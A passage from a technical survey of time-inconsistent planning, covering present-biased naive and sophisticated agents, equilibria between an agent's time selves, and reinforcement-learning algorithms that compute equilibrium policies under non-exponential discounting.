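Kleinberg and Oren call this graph a fan, because all the nodes on the line connect to the same goal. They prove that an exponentially large cost ratio occurs only in graphs that contain a large fan as a minor, meaning that we can obtain the fan by ignoring the direction of the edges, deleting parts of the graph and merging connected nodes. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) shows that if a graph has no fan minor with k nodes on its line, the cost ratio is at most (1/β)^(k−2), and that some graphs reach this limit. With β = 1/2 and k = 5, for example, the agent's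 cost is at most eight times the lowest possible.

### Later bounds

The fan requires a task whose cost grows the longer the agent delays. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) considers tasks in which the lowest cost of finishing never rises above its starting value. The agent never takes an edge that costs more than the lowest-cost path to the end from its current position, because that path would look better. Each edge therefore costs at most as much as the lowest-cost path from the start, so the total over n steps is at most n times the cost of that path.

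Gravin and colleagues also let the present bias vary at random from day to day. Occasional unbiased days do not always stop the expected cost from growing exponentially. Suppose homework becomes twice as costly each day. With probability 1/3 the student has no bias that day and does the work; otherwise the student gives present costs triple weight and puts it off. The chance that the work is still undone is multiplied by 2/3 each day while the cost doubles, so the expected cost grows by a factor of 4/3 per day. But if no action can increase the remaining cost, a high enough chance of days with little or no bias keeps the expected cost ratio below a constant, regardless of the task's length.

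Dementiev, Fomin and Ignatiev (2021) show in *Inconsistent Planning* that two agents with the same bias can have very different cost ratios just because they break ties differently. In their example, a reviewer with β = 1/2 can write reviews today at a cost of 6, or choose a distraction that costs 3 and write them tomorrow. Both options appear to cost 6, because the reviewer halves tomorrow's cost. The total cost is 6 if the reviewer works on Monday and 18 if they delay until Friday. If they toss a fair coin each day until the deadline, the expected cost is about 8.8. Dementiev and colleagues prove that the average cost ratio is easy to compute when agents break ties at random, but that its full probability distribution is intractable in general.

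A sophisticated agent, which correctly predicts its own future choices, avoids the exponential losses. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) prove that its total cost is never more than 1/β times the lowest possible. The proof works backwards from the goal. At each node, the agent could take the first edge of the lowest-cost path, and the previous stage of the proof shows that its cost from there would be at most 1/β times the lowest remaining cost. It chooses another edge only if that looks at least as good, and its bias exaggerates the immediate cost by a factor of at most 1/β.

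An agent that predicts its own behaviour almost correctly does not get the same protection. In Laibson's project, an agent with a true β of 0.5 lost nothing by believing it was 0.65. If the cost grows by a factor of 1.6 per period instead of 1.5, the same agent expects its next self to act, since 0.65 × 1.6 exceeds 1. But it prefers waiting to acting now, since 0.5 × 1.6 is below 1, so it postpones the project until the deadline. Kleinberg and colleagues show that agents who underestimate their bias can have exponential cost ratios, whereas those who overestimate it incur at most 1/β̂ times the lowest cost, where β̂ is the β they believe they have.

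The advantage reverses when the agent collects rewards instead of incurring costs. Suppose a one-off reward grows by a factor slightly below 1/β at each step until a final step. The naive agent plans to wait for the final reward but takes the reward one step early, collecting the second-largest. The sophisticated agent predicts that every later self would take the reward immediately, so it takes the smallest one at the start. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least a fraction β of the best total, while a sophisticated agent may collect an exponentially small fraction. Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which collects nothing, is outside this guarantee because it has a different discount function and no final step.

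### Removing and adding options

An agent that incurs costs on the way to a reward at the goal may also quit before reaching it. In Kleinberg and Oren's version with a reward r, the agent quits when the remaining path appears to cost more than βr. Their example is a student with β = 1/2 taking a three-week course with two projects. A week's cost to the student is 1 with no project, 4 with one and 9 with two. Completing the course brings a reward of 16, which the student counts as 8.

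The student does no projects in the first week. In the second week, doing one project now and one later appears to cost 4 + 4/2 = 6, while leaving both to the last week appears to cost 1 + 9/2 = 5.5, so the student leaves both. In the last week, two projects cost 9, which is more than 8, so the student drops the course after two weeks of effort.

If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, the student can no longer leave both to the third. The student then does one project in each of the last two weeks and completes the course. This raises the undiscounted value from −2 to 7. Each self also values the result more, with increases from −1.5 to 3 in the first week, from −1 to 2 in the second and from 0 to 4 in the third. A time-consistent agent could never gain from losing an option. The deadline helps this student because it removes a plan that the second-week self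 likes but the third-week self would not carry out.

Deleting an option can also do harm, even if the agent would never use it. Kleinberg and Oren give a graph in which the agent reaches the goal only because it mistakenly expects to take another route. The same effect occurs with β = 1/2, a reward of 20 and a first step that costs 4. After that step, the agent can take a hard route with costs of 10 and 1 or an easier-looking one with costs of 4 and 9. At the start, the hard route appears to cost 4 + 11/2 = 9.5, just below the discounted reward of 10, so the agent sets off. After the first step, the hard route appears to cost 10.5 and the other 8.5, so the agent switches and reaches the goal.

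Without the hard route, the task would appear to cost 10.5 and the agent would never start. Whether that would be a loss depends on the standard. The agent incurs a total cost of 17 for a reward of 20, so by undiscounted value it gains 3 from its mistake. By the first self's weights, the result is worth −0.5, so that self would have been better off not starting. Kleinberg and Oren compare this with someone who takes up the violin expecting to become a concert soloist, never does the necessary work, and still gets something worthwhile out of playing.

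Tang and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find which parts of a graph to delete so that a naive agent reaches the goal, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The problem is much easier for a sophisticated agent. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that if any set of deletions works, so does reducing the graph to a single path, which a program can find efficiently.

A designer may also care about how the agent gets to the goal. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager, Alice, who wants an engineer, Bob, to carry out a critical evaluation before he finishes a project. Bob has β = 1/2 and will quit if the remaining work appears to cost more than 18. Left alone, he takes a shortcut that skips the evaluation and costs 22 in total. If Alice removes the shortcut, he switches to another route that also skips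 the evaluation.

Alice succeeds by adding a low-cost link from this second route to the evaluation. From the start, the path through the link appears to cost 20.5, which Bob would refuse, so he sets off intending to stay on the second route. When he reaches the link, the evaluation appears to cost slightly less than continuing, and he takes it. His total cost is 31, although the direct route through the same evaluation would have cost 30. The plan works perfectly by Alice's standard, but it exploits Bob's inconsistency and leaves him 9 worse off, by his own undiscounted costs, than if she had left the project alone.

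## Sophisticated planning as a game between time selves

Alice's plan works because Bob does not foresee what he will do when he reaches the link. A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices but cannot dictate them, so it must plan around them as it would around the choices of people with different aims. Game theory covers this situation and provides both a definition of sophisticated planning and a list of its difficulties.

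### The game and its solution

Lattimore and Hutter set up a game with one player per time step. Player k chooses only the action at step k and ranks the resulting rewards by its own discount weights. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* uses the same kind of game.

A policy is a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, the self whose turn it is cannot gain by changing its action while the other selves follow the policy. The definition covers histories that the policy never produces, because a self has to know what would follow each of its options. When the weights depend only on delay, these equilibria are Skalse and Abate's sophisticated policies, except that Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic ones.

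In their example, self 1 gives step 1 a weight of 2, step 2 a weight of 1 and step 3 a weight of 2. Self 2 gives step 2 a weight of 3 and step 3 a weight of 1.

| Plan | Rewards | Value to self 1 | Value to self 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 4 immediately | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Wait, then take 3 | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Wait twice | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

Backward induction starts with the last choice. If self 1 waits, self 2 will take the 3, because it values that plan at 9 and waiting again at 6. So self 1 is choosing between 8 and 5, and it takes the 4. A naive self 1 would wait, hoping for 9, and end up with 5.

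### What a self will pay to bind the next one

If self 1 could force self 2 to wait, it would get 9 instead of 8 by its own weights. It would therefore give up as much as half a unit of reward at step 1, which it values at 1, to have that control. In general, the most the first self would give up to control all its successors is its first-self regret under the equilibrium policy.

Self 1 could penalize taking the 3 instead of removing that option. A penalty of slightly more than 1 would be enough to make self 2 prefer to wait, so the agent would never incur it.

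Self 2 would benefit from the restriction too. In equilibrium it gets nothing because self 1 has already ended the game, but if it had to wait, it would get 6. Self 2 can't credibly promise to wait, because once self 1 has relied on the promise, self 2 does better by breaking it.

People do impose such restrictions on themselves, sometimes paying to do so. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) cites surveys in which shoppers buy tempting goods in small packages although larger ones are much cheaper per unit, and a study of students who set themselves deadlines for term papers.

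### Existence without a last step

Backward induction always finds an equilibrium if the game has a last step and finitely many actions. A game that goes on forever has no last choice to start from, so Lattimore and Hutter cut the game off at step T by setting all later rewards to zero, then solve the shortened game. Doing this for every T produces an infinite sequence of policies.

With finitely many actions and observations, infinitely many policies on the list must agree on the first action. Among those, infinitely many must agree on what to do after every history of length one, and so on. The actions agreed on at each step define a limit policy. If some self could gain by deviating from the limit policy, it could also gain by deviating in a game cut off late enough, because the rewards after the cut-off hardly matter. But no self can gain by deviating from the policies on the list in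 this way, so the limit policy is an equilibrium.

The argument works only if late rewards are negligible under all policies at once, as the journal version of the paper requires. Without this condition there may be no equilibrium, even a randomised one. In the undiscounted stopping problem, each self would get more if the next self stopped than if it stopped now, so every self waits. But then nobody collects anything, and any self would gain by stopping.

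### Equilibria that randomise

The limit policy may depend on the whole history. Many researchers prefer a stationary policy, which is simpler to describe and compute, but a stationary equilibrium may have to randomise. *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a continuous-time example with two states, poor and rich, and a discount function that is the average of e^(−t) and e^(−2t).

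In each state, the agent chooses a rate between 0 and 1 of switching to the other state. The rewards make intermediate rates unattractive, so each self either stays (rate 0) or leaves (rate 1). Leaving the poor state reduces the reward by 0.875 per unit of time, so it is worthwhile only if the rich state is worth at least 0.875 more than the poor one. Leaving the rich state brings an extra reward of 1, so it is worthwhile if the difference in worth between the states is below 1. That difference depends on what later selves will do.

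| Policy in the poor state | Policy in the rich state | Advantage of the rich state | A self gains by |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0.833 | leaving the rich state |
| stay | leave | 0.880 | leaving the poor state |
| leave | leave | 0.871 | staying in the poor state |
| leave | stay | 0.828 | staying in the poor state |

None of the four policies is an equilibrium. In the poor state, the current self wants to leave if later selves would stay, and to stay if they would leave. The selves can reach an equilibrium by randomising, each leaving the poor state with a probability of about 0.36. The advantage is then exactly 0.875, which makes each self indifferent between leaving and staying, so it has no reason to change this probability.

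An agent that discounts exponentially never needs to randomise. If two actions are equally good for its current self, they are equally good for its earlier selves too, so it can always choose the same one. For other agents, how a later self breaks a tie may matter to an earlier self, and the probability of each action then affects the earlier self's choice.

Bayraktar and colleagues prove that a randomised equilibrium exists by adding a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to λ times the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how random it is. Each self then has exactly one best response to its successors' policy, the softmax rule with α = 1/λ. This response changes smoothly with the successors' policy, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a policy that is the best response to itself. As λ shrinks to zero, a sequence of these policies converges to an equilibrium of the original problem.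 The proof applies to problems with finitely many states, a continuous range of actions and any discount function with a finite sum. This includes the weights 1/(1 + kt)^p with p > 1, but excludes the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt).

*Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (Cao and Wang, 2026) extends this method to countably infinite state spaces. Rewards may grow without limit across states, provided that the transitions tend to bring the agent back from the most extreme ones. The transition probabilities may also change with time, so the equilibrium policy may depend on time as well as on the state.

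Earlier work by Jaśkiewicz and Nowak allows even more general state spaces but only quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Bayraktar and colleagues report that Jaśkiewicz and Nowak proved that a stationary equilibrium exists in which the agent randomises between at most two actions in each state. Two are enough because, when a later self is indifferent between several actions, earlier selves care only about the value of those actions when discounted by δ alone. Mixing the actions with the highest and lowest such values can produce any average in between. The agent does not need to randomise under further conditions, roughly that no single state ever has a positive probability.

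These results may seem to conflict, but they concern different sets of policies.

| Problem | Discounting | Equilibrium policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on episode length | any | deterministic and stationary |
| No last step, finitely many actions | any that makes late rewards negligible | deterministic, may depend on the whole history |
| No last step, finitely many states, continuous actions | any with a finite sum | stationary, may randomise |
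| No last step, general states | quasi-hyperbolic | stationary, mixes at most two actions per state |
| No last step, countably many states, unbounded rewards | any with a finite sum | depends on state and date, may randomise |

Cao and Wang write that a pure equilibrium, meaning one without randomisation, may not exist even with finitely many states. This is true of stationary policies, but an agent with a memory often doesn't need to randomise, as in the earlier example where it chooses "down" on every 34th visit.

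### More than one equilibrium

In the stopping problem, Lattimore and Hutter's agent with a two-step horizon never stops if it is naive. If it is sophisticated, the game between its time selves has exactly two equilibria. Each self prefers to wait if the next self will stop, and to stop if the next self will wait, so the agent plans to stop either at every odd step or at every even step. It receives a reward of 1/2 at step 1 under the first policy and 2/3 at step 2 under the second.

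Truncating the game shows where the two equilibria come from. If the game ends at step T, self T must stop, so self T − 1 waits, self T − 2 stops, and so on back to the start. The agent stops immediately if T is odd and at step 2 if T is even, however distant T is. Without a last step, nothing determines which of the two policies the selves will follow.

Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can choose the better equilibrium by waiting, because it moves first. But self 2 could use the same argument to choose the equilibrium it prefers, in which it waits and self 3 stops, which gives it 3/4. If every self could do this, no self would ever stop, and the sophisticated agent would behave exactly like the naive one.

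They also state that the equilibrium is unique if no self values two policies equally. This is true of games with a last step but can fail in others. For example, if the agent gives small weights of 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the steps beyond its horizon, no self is indifferent between stopping at two different steps, but both alternating policies are still equilibria.

The problem also arises in ordinary saving decisions. Krusell and Smith showed in 2003 that a quasi-hyperbolic saver with an infinite horizon can have a continuum of equilibria, even if decisions depend only on current wealth. Two people with identical preferences and wealth could therefore save different amounts, each correctly predicting their own behaviour. *On uniqueness of time-consistent Markov policies for quasi-hyperbolic consumers under uncertainty* gives conditions under which a saver facing uncertainty has only one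 such equilibrium. Adding an entropy bonus can also rule out multiple equilibria. Cao and Wang prove that only one exists if discounting is strong enough, but this condition becomes harder to meet as the bonus shrinks.

Ties can produce several equilibria even in a short game. In an example by Skalse and Abate, the agent can go right for a reward of 1/2 now or go left to a second choice. There, going right brings 1 immediately and going left brings 2 one step later. With hyperbolic weights and k = 1, the self at the second choice values both options at 1, while the self at the start values them at 1/2 and 2/3.

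Always going left is an equilibrium, because the first self values going left at 2/3 and going right at 1/2. Always going right is another, because the first self then values both directions at 1/2. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin at each choice, going left at the start is worth 7/12, the average of 1/2 and 2/3. Going right is still worth only 1/2, so it is a mistake there. Averaging two sophisticated policies can therefore produce a policy that is not sophisticated. Tossing one coin at the start to decide which policy to follow throughout avoids this problem.

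Skalse and Abate obtain a single sophisticated Q-function by adopting the convention that the agent chooses with equal probability between tied actions.

### Equilibrium play is not reward maximisation

An equilibrium agent is not just maximising reward with different weights. To prove this, Lattimore and Hutter add a random event that leads the agent to one of two versions of the three-step example, which differ only in whether the tempting reward at the second step is 3 or 1.

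In the version with the 3, the agent takes the 4 immediately, as before. In the other version, self 2 values taking the 1 at 3 and waiting at 6, so it would wait. Self 1 therefore expects to get 9 and waits too, so reducing a reward that the agent never collects has changed its first action.

An agent that maximises with fixed weights cannot behave like this, except in a tie. If it prefers taking the 4 to waiting twice, making a third plan worse does not change that preference. The equilibrium agent's choice changes because the smaller temptation changes what self 2 will do.

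### Does self-knowledge help?

Self-knowledge can keep an agent from postponing an unpleasant task, but it can also make the agent take a growing reward too early. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this with a person who has a free ticket to just one of the films in the four-Saturdays example, which are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. Again, β = 1/2 and δ = 1. The first self most wants to wait for the last film, which it values at 6.5.

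On the third Saturday, the person would rather see the film worth 8 than wait for one that seems worth 6.5. A sophisticated self 2 knows this, so it compares 5 now with 8/2 = 4 and goes to the second film. Self 1 foresees that, compares 3 with 5/2 = 2.5, and uses the ticket on the worst film. The naive person keeps expecting to wait for the last film but, on the third Saturday, sees the one worth 8.

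The later selves' sophistication causes the harm. If only self 1 were sophisticated, it would predict that self 2 would wait and self 3 would see the film worth 8, so it would wait too. A self never loses, by its own weights, from predicting its successors correctly if their behaviour stays the same, but making the whole agent sophisticated changes their behaviour.

In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) find a similar complication in saving. Their agent spends a fixed amount of wealth over a finite life and gets utility c^(1−θ)/(1−θ) from consuming c in a period, or log c if θ = 1. The higher θ is, the more the agent dislikes uneven consumption over time. They prove that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one in every period if and only if θ ≥ 1, whatever the discount weights. At θ = 1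 the two agents save the same share, as Pollak showed in 1968.

For a three-period life with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, their formulas give the following shares:

| θ | Naive agent saves at first | Sophisticated agent saves at first | Next self spends of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 31.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.6% |

Groneck and colleagues object that the argument for saving more to make up for a known present bias treats the later selves as naive, when they are sophisticated too. Pollak's result is commonly explained by two effects that cancel out. A sophisticated agent expects the next self to overspend, which makes saving less worthwhile, but also expects the last self to be poorer as a result and need the money more. Groneck and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because it describes only the sophisticated agent, while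 a change in the discount weights also alters how much the naive agent saves.

The result depends on each self spending a share of wealth that does not vary with how much wealth there is. It fails when wages are risky or borrowing is limited, because today's self can then influence the share that later selves spend. Campaigns that teach people about their present bias may therefore raise or lower saving, depending on how strongly people dislike uneven consumption and what risks they face.

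### Should an agent play an equilibrium?

Lattimore and Hutter call equilibrium play "arguably rational" for an agent that knows all its future weights, but they doubt it is always right. One reason appears in their three-step example, where selves 1 and 2 both prefer waiting twice to the equilibrium, and self 3 would also gain from it if it gives its own step any weight. The equilibrium is only the best the selves can do without a way to bind each other. They see the lack of a unique equilibrium as a further reason to give an agent time-consistent weights.

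A resolute agent would get the 9. But to account for human self-control, resolute choice has to explain why the second self keeps to the plan. McClennen and the philosopher Michael Bratman suggested that people avoid reconsidering their earlier plans. Ainslie objects that people sometimes reconsider a plan while fully aware of the temptation, and still keep to it.

### Bargaining between selves

Ainslie's own explanation is that people treat each choice as a test case for later ones. An alcoholic who takes one drink loses confidence in staying sober, and so has much less reason to refuse the next. The selves are in a kind of repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like to give in while the others hold out. After a lapse, later selves give in because holding out seems pointless, not to retaliate.

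This bargaining can be an equilibrium of the game between selves if policies can depend on history. Take the earlier exercise example, with a cost of 8, a benefit of 10 a day later and β = 0.7, and let δ = 0.95. Exercising today is worth −1.35 on its own, so the only stationary equilibrium is to nap every day. Now suppose each self exercises as long as no earlier self has skipped a day, and otherwise naps. The later workouts then happen only if today's self exercises, and today's self values them at 19.95. Exercising is worth 18.6 in total and napping is worth 0, so the agent exercises.

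The arrangement is fragile because, after a lapse, every self would be better off if the agent started exercising again. If today's self expects its successors to do so, it can nap today and still enjoy the 19.95. The arrangement also fails if the last day is known, because the last self will nap whatever happened before, and therefore so will each self before it.

Ainslie describes the same weakness in people, who look for reasons to make an exception, such as New Year's Eve or a birthday. A rule is easier to keep when it is clear what would break it. In the studies Ainslie cites, about half of alcoholics manage to quit, but only 5% of overweight dieters lose weight for the long term. A dieter has to eat something, so no single meal clearly breaks the rule.

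A thought experiment by John Monterosso and Ainslie supports the idea of a test case. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit learns for certain that they will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever they do now. Refusing a cigarette today seems pointless. If they learn instead that they will never smoke again after today, one cigarette seems harmless. Today's restraint is worthwhile only if later choices depend on it. A stationary policy rules out that dependence by definition whenever the agent returns to the same state.

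Ainslie argues that bargaining requires hyperbolic discounting, because hyperbolic weights stay relatively high at long delays. With k = 0.9, a reward of 10 arriving in 10 steps is worth 1, and a series of four such rewards, 10 steps apart, is worth 2.15. With exponential weights that give the first reward the same value, the series is worth only 1.11. But this comparison assumes very steep exponential discounting, about 21% per step. In the exercise example, quasi-hyperbolic weights with δ = 0.95 easily support bargaining. Ainslie replies that people have to learn such patience over long delays, so a model should not assume it.

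In a 2001 study by Kirby and Guastello, students chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, either one pair at a time or for five pairs at once. They chose the larger rewards more often when they decided on all five pairs together. Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water showed a similar effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because deciding everything at once is a form of commitment, and most models of present bias predict that it makes people more patient.

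A third group of Kirby and Guastello's students chose one pair at a time, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience was between that of the other two groups. The bargaining theory predicts this result, although the students may also have taken the remark as a hint about how to choose. Ainslie accepts that direct evidence for the theory is hard to obtain, and that adopting it means giving up on predicting a single choice from a person's incentives.

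### One self with temptations

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that a person has a single, consistent ranking, but that this ranking covers sets of options as well as the options themselves. Each option x has an ordinary utility u(x) and a temptation value v(x). The value of a set is

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y range over the options in the set. The person chooses the option with the highest u + v, and pays a cost of self-control equal to the temptation value they forgo.

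Suppose exercising has u = 5 and v = 0, and napping has u = 0 and v = 3. With both options available, the person exercises, and the set is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If exercising is the only option, the set is worth 5. The person would therefore give up as much as 3 units of utility to remove the option of napping, even though they would not take it. A sophisticated agent in the game between selves would give up nothing, because removing an option its later selves would always refuse does not change what they do. Experiments could in principle use this difference to tell the two models apart.

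Because the person's ranking never changes, a researcher doesn't have to decide which self's preferences count or which equilibrium the selves will play. A later version of the model for repeated choices has a recursive value function, much like the Bellman equation. The drawback is that the model adds a second function, v, which a researcher has to estimate from choices along with u.

Ainslie objects that self-control often takes little effort when temptation is strong. Some Orthodox Jews who smoke on other days never smoke on the Sabbath and report that abstaining then is easy. Gul and Pesendorfer's model can account for this if cigarettes are left out of the options on the Sabbath. But the cigarettes are still within reach, and only the smoker's own rule excludes them, so the model would assume the kind of self-control that Ainslie's theory is meant to explain.

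## Computing and learning equilibrium policies

A program that plans for a standard agent can improve a policy one action at a time. Each improvement raises the policy's value or leaves it the same in every state, so the program can continue until no improvements are left. A time-inconsistent agent has no value that always rises in this way, because a change that helps the self who acts can hurt earlier selves. Programs can still find equilibrium policies, but they have to store more values, and they may never converge if the problem has no final time step.

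### Why improvement fails

In each round, policy iteration switches every state to the action that is best given the current policy's values. In the gym example with hyperbolic weights and k = 1, suppose policy iteration starts with the policy of buying a membership and exercising.

| Round | Policy | Value to the self at the start | Value to the self at the gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | buy, then exercise | 1 | −1 |
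| 1 | buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | go home immediately | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the program changes the action at the gym, and the self there gains 1. It doesn't change the action at the start, because buying still looked worthwhile under the old policy, so the first self loses 2. In the second round, the program also changes the action at the start, then stops. The result is an equilibrium, but the first self likes it less than the initial policy.

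With exponential discounting, the two selves' values for being at the gym would rise together. Here, the first self's value fell from 2 to 0 while the other's rose from −1 to 0. Value iteration therefore has no correct number to store for the gym, because it updates only one number for each state.

The same failure can occur without any discounting. Suppose an agent values a gamble at its mean minus its variance. With probability 1/2 it gets nothing, and otherwise it reaches a state where it can take either 1 or 2 for certain. Once there, it prefers the 2. Beforehand, the plan to take the 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it is worth 0.25, while the plan to take the 2 has a mean and a variance of 1, so it is worth 0. Switching from the 1 to the 2 therefore improves the later choice but makes the earlier self worse off. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach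 to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) uses a counterexample by Sobel to show that policy improvement can fail.

### Progress from the last step backwards

If the problem has a last step, policy iteration still reaches an equilibrium. The last self's action is correct after one round, the last two selves' actions after two rounds, and so on. The program can never return to an earlier policy, because at the latest step where a round changes an action, the self gains and the selves after it are unaffected. Each round therefore makes progress, measured from the end, that no later round can undo.

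Policy iteration may cycle forever if the game has no last step. In Lattimore and Hutter's stopping problem, each self of the agent with a two-step horizon prefers to do the opposite of the next self. If policy iteration starts with every self stopping, it switches them all to waiting in one round and back to stopping in the next, so it never finds either of the two equilibria, in which the selves alternate between stopping and waiting. If the game has a last step, the selves' choices settle one step per round, starting from the last.

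### The extended Bellman equations

A more direct method is to work backwards once, keeping a separate value for each self that may judge the outcome. Let F(s, t; τ) be the value of following the policy from state s at step t onward, as judged by self τ. After the last step T, F is 0. The inputs are the transition probabilities, the rewards and the discount function. For t = T, T − 1, ..., 1, the program does the following:

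1. In each state s, it chooses the action that maximises E[r + F(s′, t + 1; t)].
2. For each self τ ≤ t, it calculates F(s, t; τ) = E[d(t − τ)r + F(s′, t + 1; τ)], using the action it has just chosen.

The output is an action for every state and step. For hyperbolic agents, this is the same calculation that Evans and colleagues' program performs for the sophisticated agent.

Tomas Björk and Agatha Murgoci developed a general theory of such equations, with a discrete-time version in 2014. They write the result as the ordinary Bellman equation with a correction. Let V be the value that each self gives to its own future, so V(s, t) = F(s, t; t). Then the equation is

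V(s, t) = maxₐ E[r + V(s′, t + 1) + (F(s′, t + 1; t) − V(s′, t + 1))].

The term in the inner brackets is the current self's value for the future minus the next self's. If the benefits of exercise were worth 40 instead of 30, the self at the gym would exercise, and would value doing so at −16 + 20 = 4. The first self would value it at −8 + 13.33 = 5.33. The difference is 1.33, so buying a membership would be worth −1 + 4 + 1.33 = 4.33 to the first self.

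The equations also apply if a self's evaluation depends on its state as well as the date, for example when an investor's attitude to risk depends on current wealth. F then needs the evaluating self's state as another argument. If the objective includes a variance, the program must also compute the expected square of the final result, because a variance is not an average of later variances.

### Learning without a model

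Lesmana and Pun turned these equations into a class of algorithms that they call backward policy iteration. The algorithms evaluate and improve a starting policy one step at a time, from the last step to the first. One pass is enough if the values are exact. An agent that has to estimate them from experience makes repeated passes, and each step's estimates become reliable only after those of later steps. Lesmana and Pun derived a version of Q-learning from this method and tested their approach on a portfolio problem, in which an investor weighs expected final wealth against its variance.

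Lesmana, Su and Pun (2022), in *Reinventing Policy Iteration Under Time Inconsistency*, consider problems without a last step. They find that standard policy iteration has both merits and shortcomings as a way to reach an equilibrium. One merit is that if the algorithm stops, it has found an equilibrium, which follows from the definition of equilibrium. They also propose backward Q-learning, an algorithm that aims for an equilibrium policy under non-exponential discounting, and compare it with other approximate forms of policy iteration in two gridworlds.

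For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, we can get a learning rule by changing one line of ordinary Q-learning. The agent keeps two tables. R(s, a) is its average immediate reward for action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of that action followed by the agent's own policy, discounted by δ alone. Its current self values the action at

C(s, a) = (1 − β)R(s, a) + βQ(s, a),

which equals the immediate reward plus βδ times the value of what follows. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent moves R(s, a) a little towards r and Q(s, a) a little towards

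r + δQ(s′, a′), where a′ maximises C(s′, a′).

Ordinary Q-learning would use the a′ that maximises Q(s′, a′). An agent that learned Q this way but acted on C would be naive. In the gym example with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, ordinary Q-learning gives buying a membership a Q-value of −1 + 14 = 13, which is based on the agent exercising. The modified rule gives −1 because the agent will actually go home.

If these estimates converge after the agent has tried every action often enough, its policy is an equilibrium. But they may never converge, for example if every stationary equilibrium is randomised. In 2024, Eshwar and colleagues proposed a model-free algorithm for quasi-hyperbolic agents. If it converges, its limit is also guaranteed to be an equilibrium. They tested it on an inventory problem with random demand.

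Cao and Wang observe that many other learning algorithms for hyperbolic discounting mainly compute the first self's best plan, which is the resolute agent's policy, rather than an equilibrium policy.

### The cost in memory and data

The number of values an equilibrium learner must store depends on how its selves differ. The counts in the table are for 20 locations, four actions and 11 steps, with separate values for each step.

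| Learner | Values stored |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 880 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic (R and Q) | 1,760 |
| Mean minus variance (expected result and its square) | 1,760 |
| Any discount function of the delay | 5,280 |
| Evaluation also depends on the evaluating self's location | 88,880 |

An agent that keeps separate values for each evaluating self can update all of them from one observed transition. The additional updates take more computing time but do not require correspondingly more experience.

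Equilibrium learning can still need much more data when a later self is nearly indifferent. Suppose the benefits of exercise average 33, with a standard deviation of 10 across visits, and the self at the gym gains only 0.5 on average by exercising. The agent needs about 400 observations to distinguish this gain from zero by two standard errors. Until then, it may wrongly conclude that it will go home.

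The self at the gym would lose 0.5 from that mistake, but the first self would lose 3, because it values exercising at −8 + 11 = 3. An exponential learner can tolerate near-ties, because its earlier selves are nearly indifferent too. But for an equilibrium learner, a tiny change in an estimate can change a later action, and an earlier self's value can change sharply as a result.

### Softmax policy iteration

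Randomising with a softmax rule removes these jumps. Cao and Wang, whose entropy bonus of weight λ leads to such a rule, use it to build a policy iteration algorithm for problems with no last step. The inputs are the model, λ and an initial guess at the continuation values, which are the values of each possible next state as judged by the current self. Each iteration has two steps:

1. In each state, set the probability of each action in proportion to exp(H/λ), where H is the immediate reward plus the expected continuation value.
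2. Calculate the continuation values of this new policy, including the entropy bonuses.

The output is the latest policy. Cao and Wang assume that the discount function is a weighted average of exponentials ρ^t, with no ρ above some limit ρ₀. The second step then performs ordinary policy evaluation for each ρ and averages the results.

They prove that the algorithm converges if discounting is strong enough. An error of ε in the continuation values changes the softmax probabilities by at most about ε/λ. The altered policy then changes the next continuation values, but discounting reduces the effect. Overall, each iteration multiplies the error by at most

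θ = ρ₀C₁/(λ(1 − ρ₀C₀)),

where C₀ and C₁ are constants that depend on the rewards and transitions but not on ρ₀. If ρ₀C₀ and θ are both below 1, the error shrinks exponentially, and the problem with the entropy bonus has only one equilibrium.

The entropy bonus also distorts the answer, because it makes the agent choose worse actions some of the time. Cao and Wang therefore bound how much any self could gain in the original problem by deviating from the nth policy. When the state space is finite, the bound is

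εₙ ≤ C[λ(1 + |ln λ|) + θⁿ⁻¹D],

where C is another constant and D is the error in the initial guess. The first term is the bias from the entropy bonus, and the second is the remaining iteration error. Reducing λ makes the first term smaller, but it raises θ and so slows convergence. The table shows the trade-off in an example where θ = 0.05/λ.

| λ | Bias term | θ | Iterations to reduce the iteration error 1,000-fold |
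|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 38 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | no guarantee |

The theorem no longer applies once λ is small enough for θ to reach 1, so for a fixed discount function it cannot guarantee that the error shrinks to zero.

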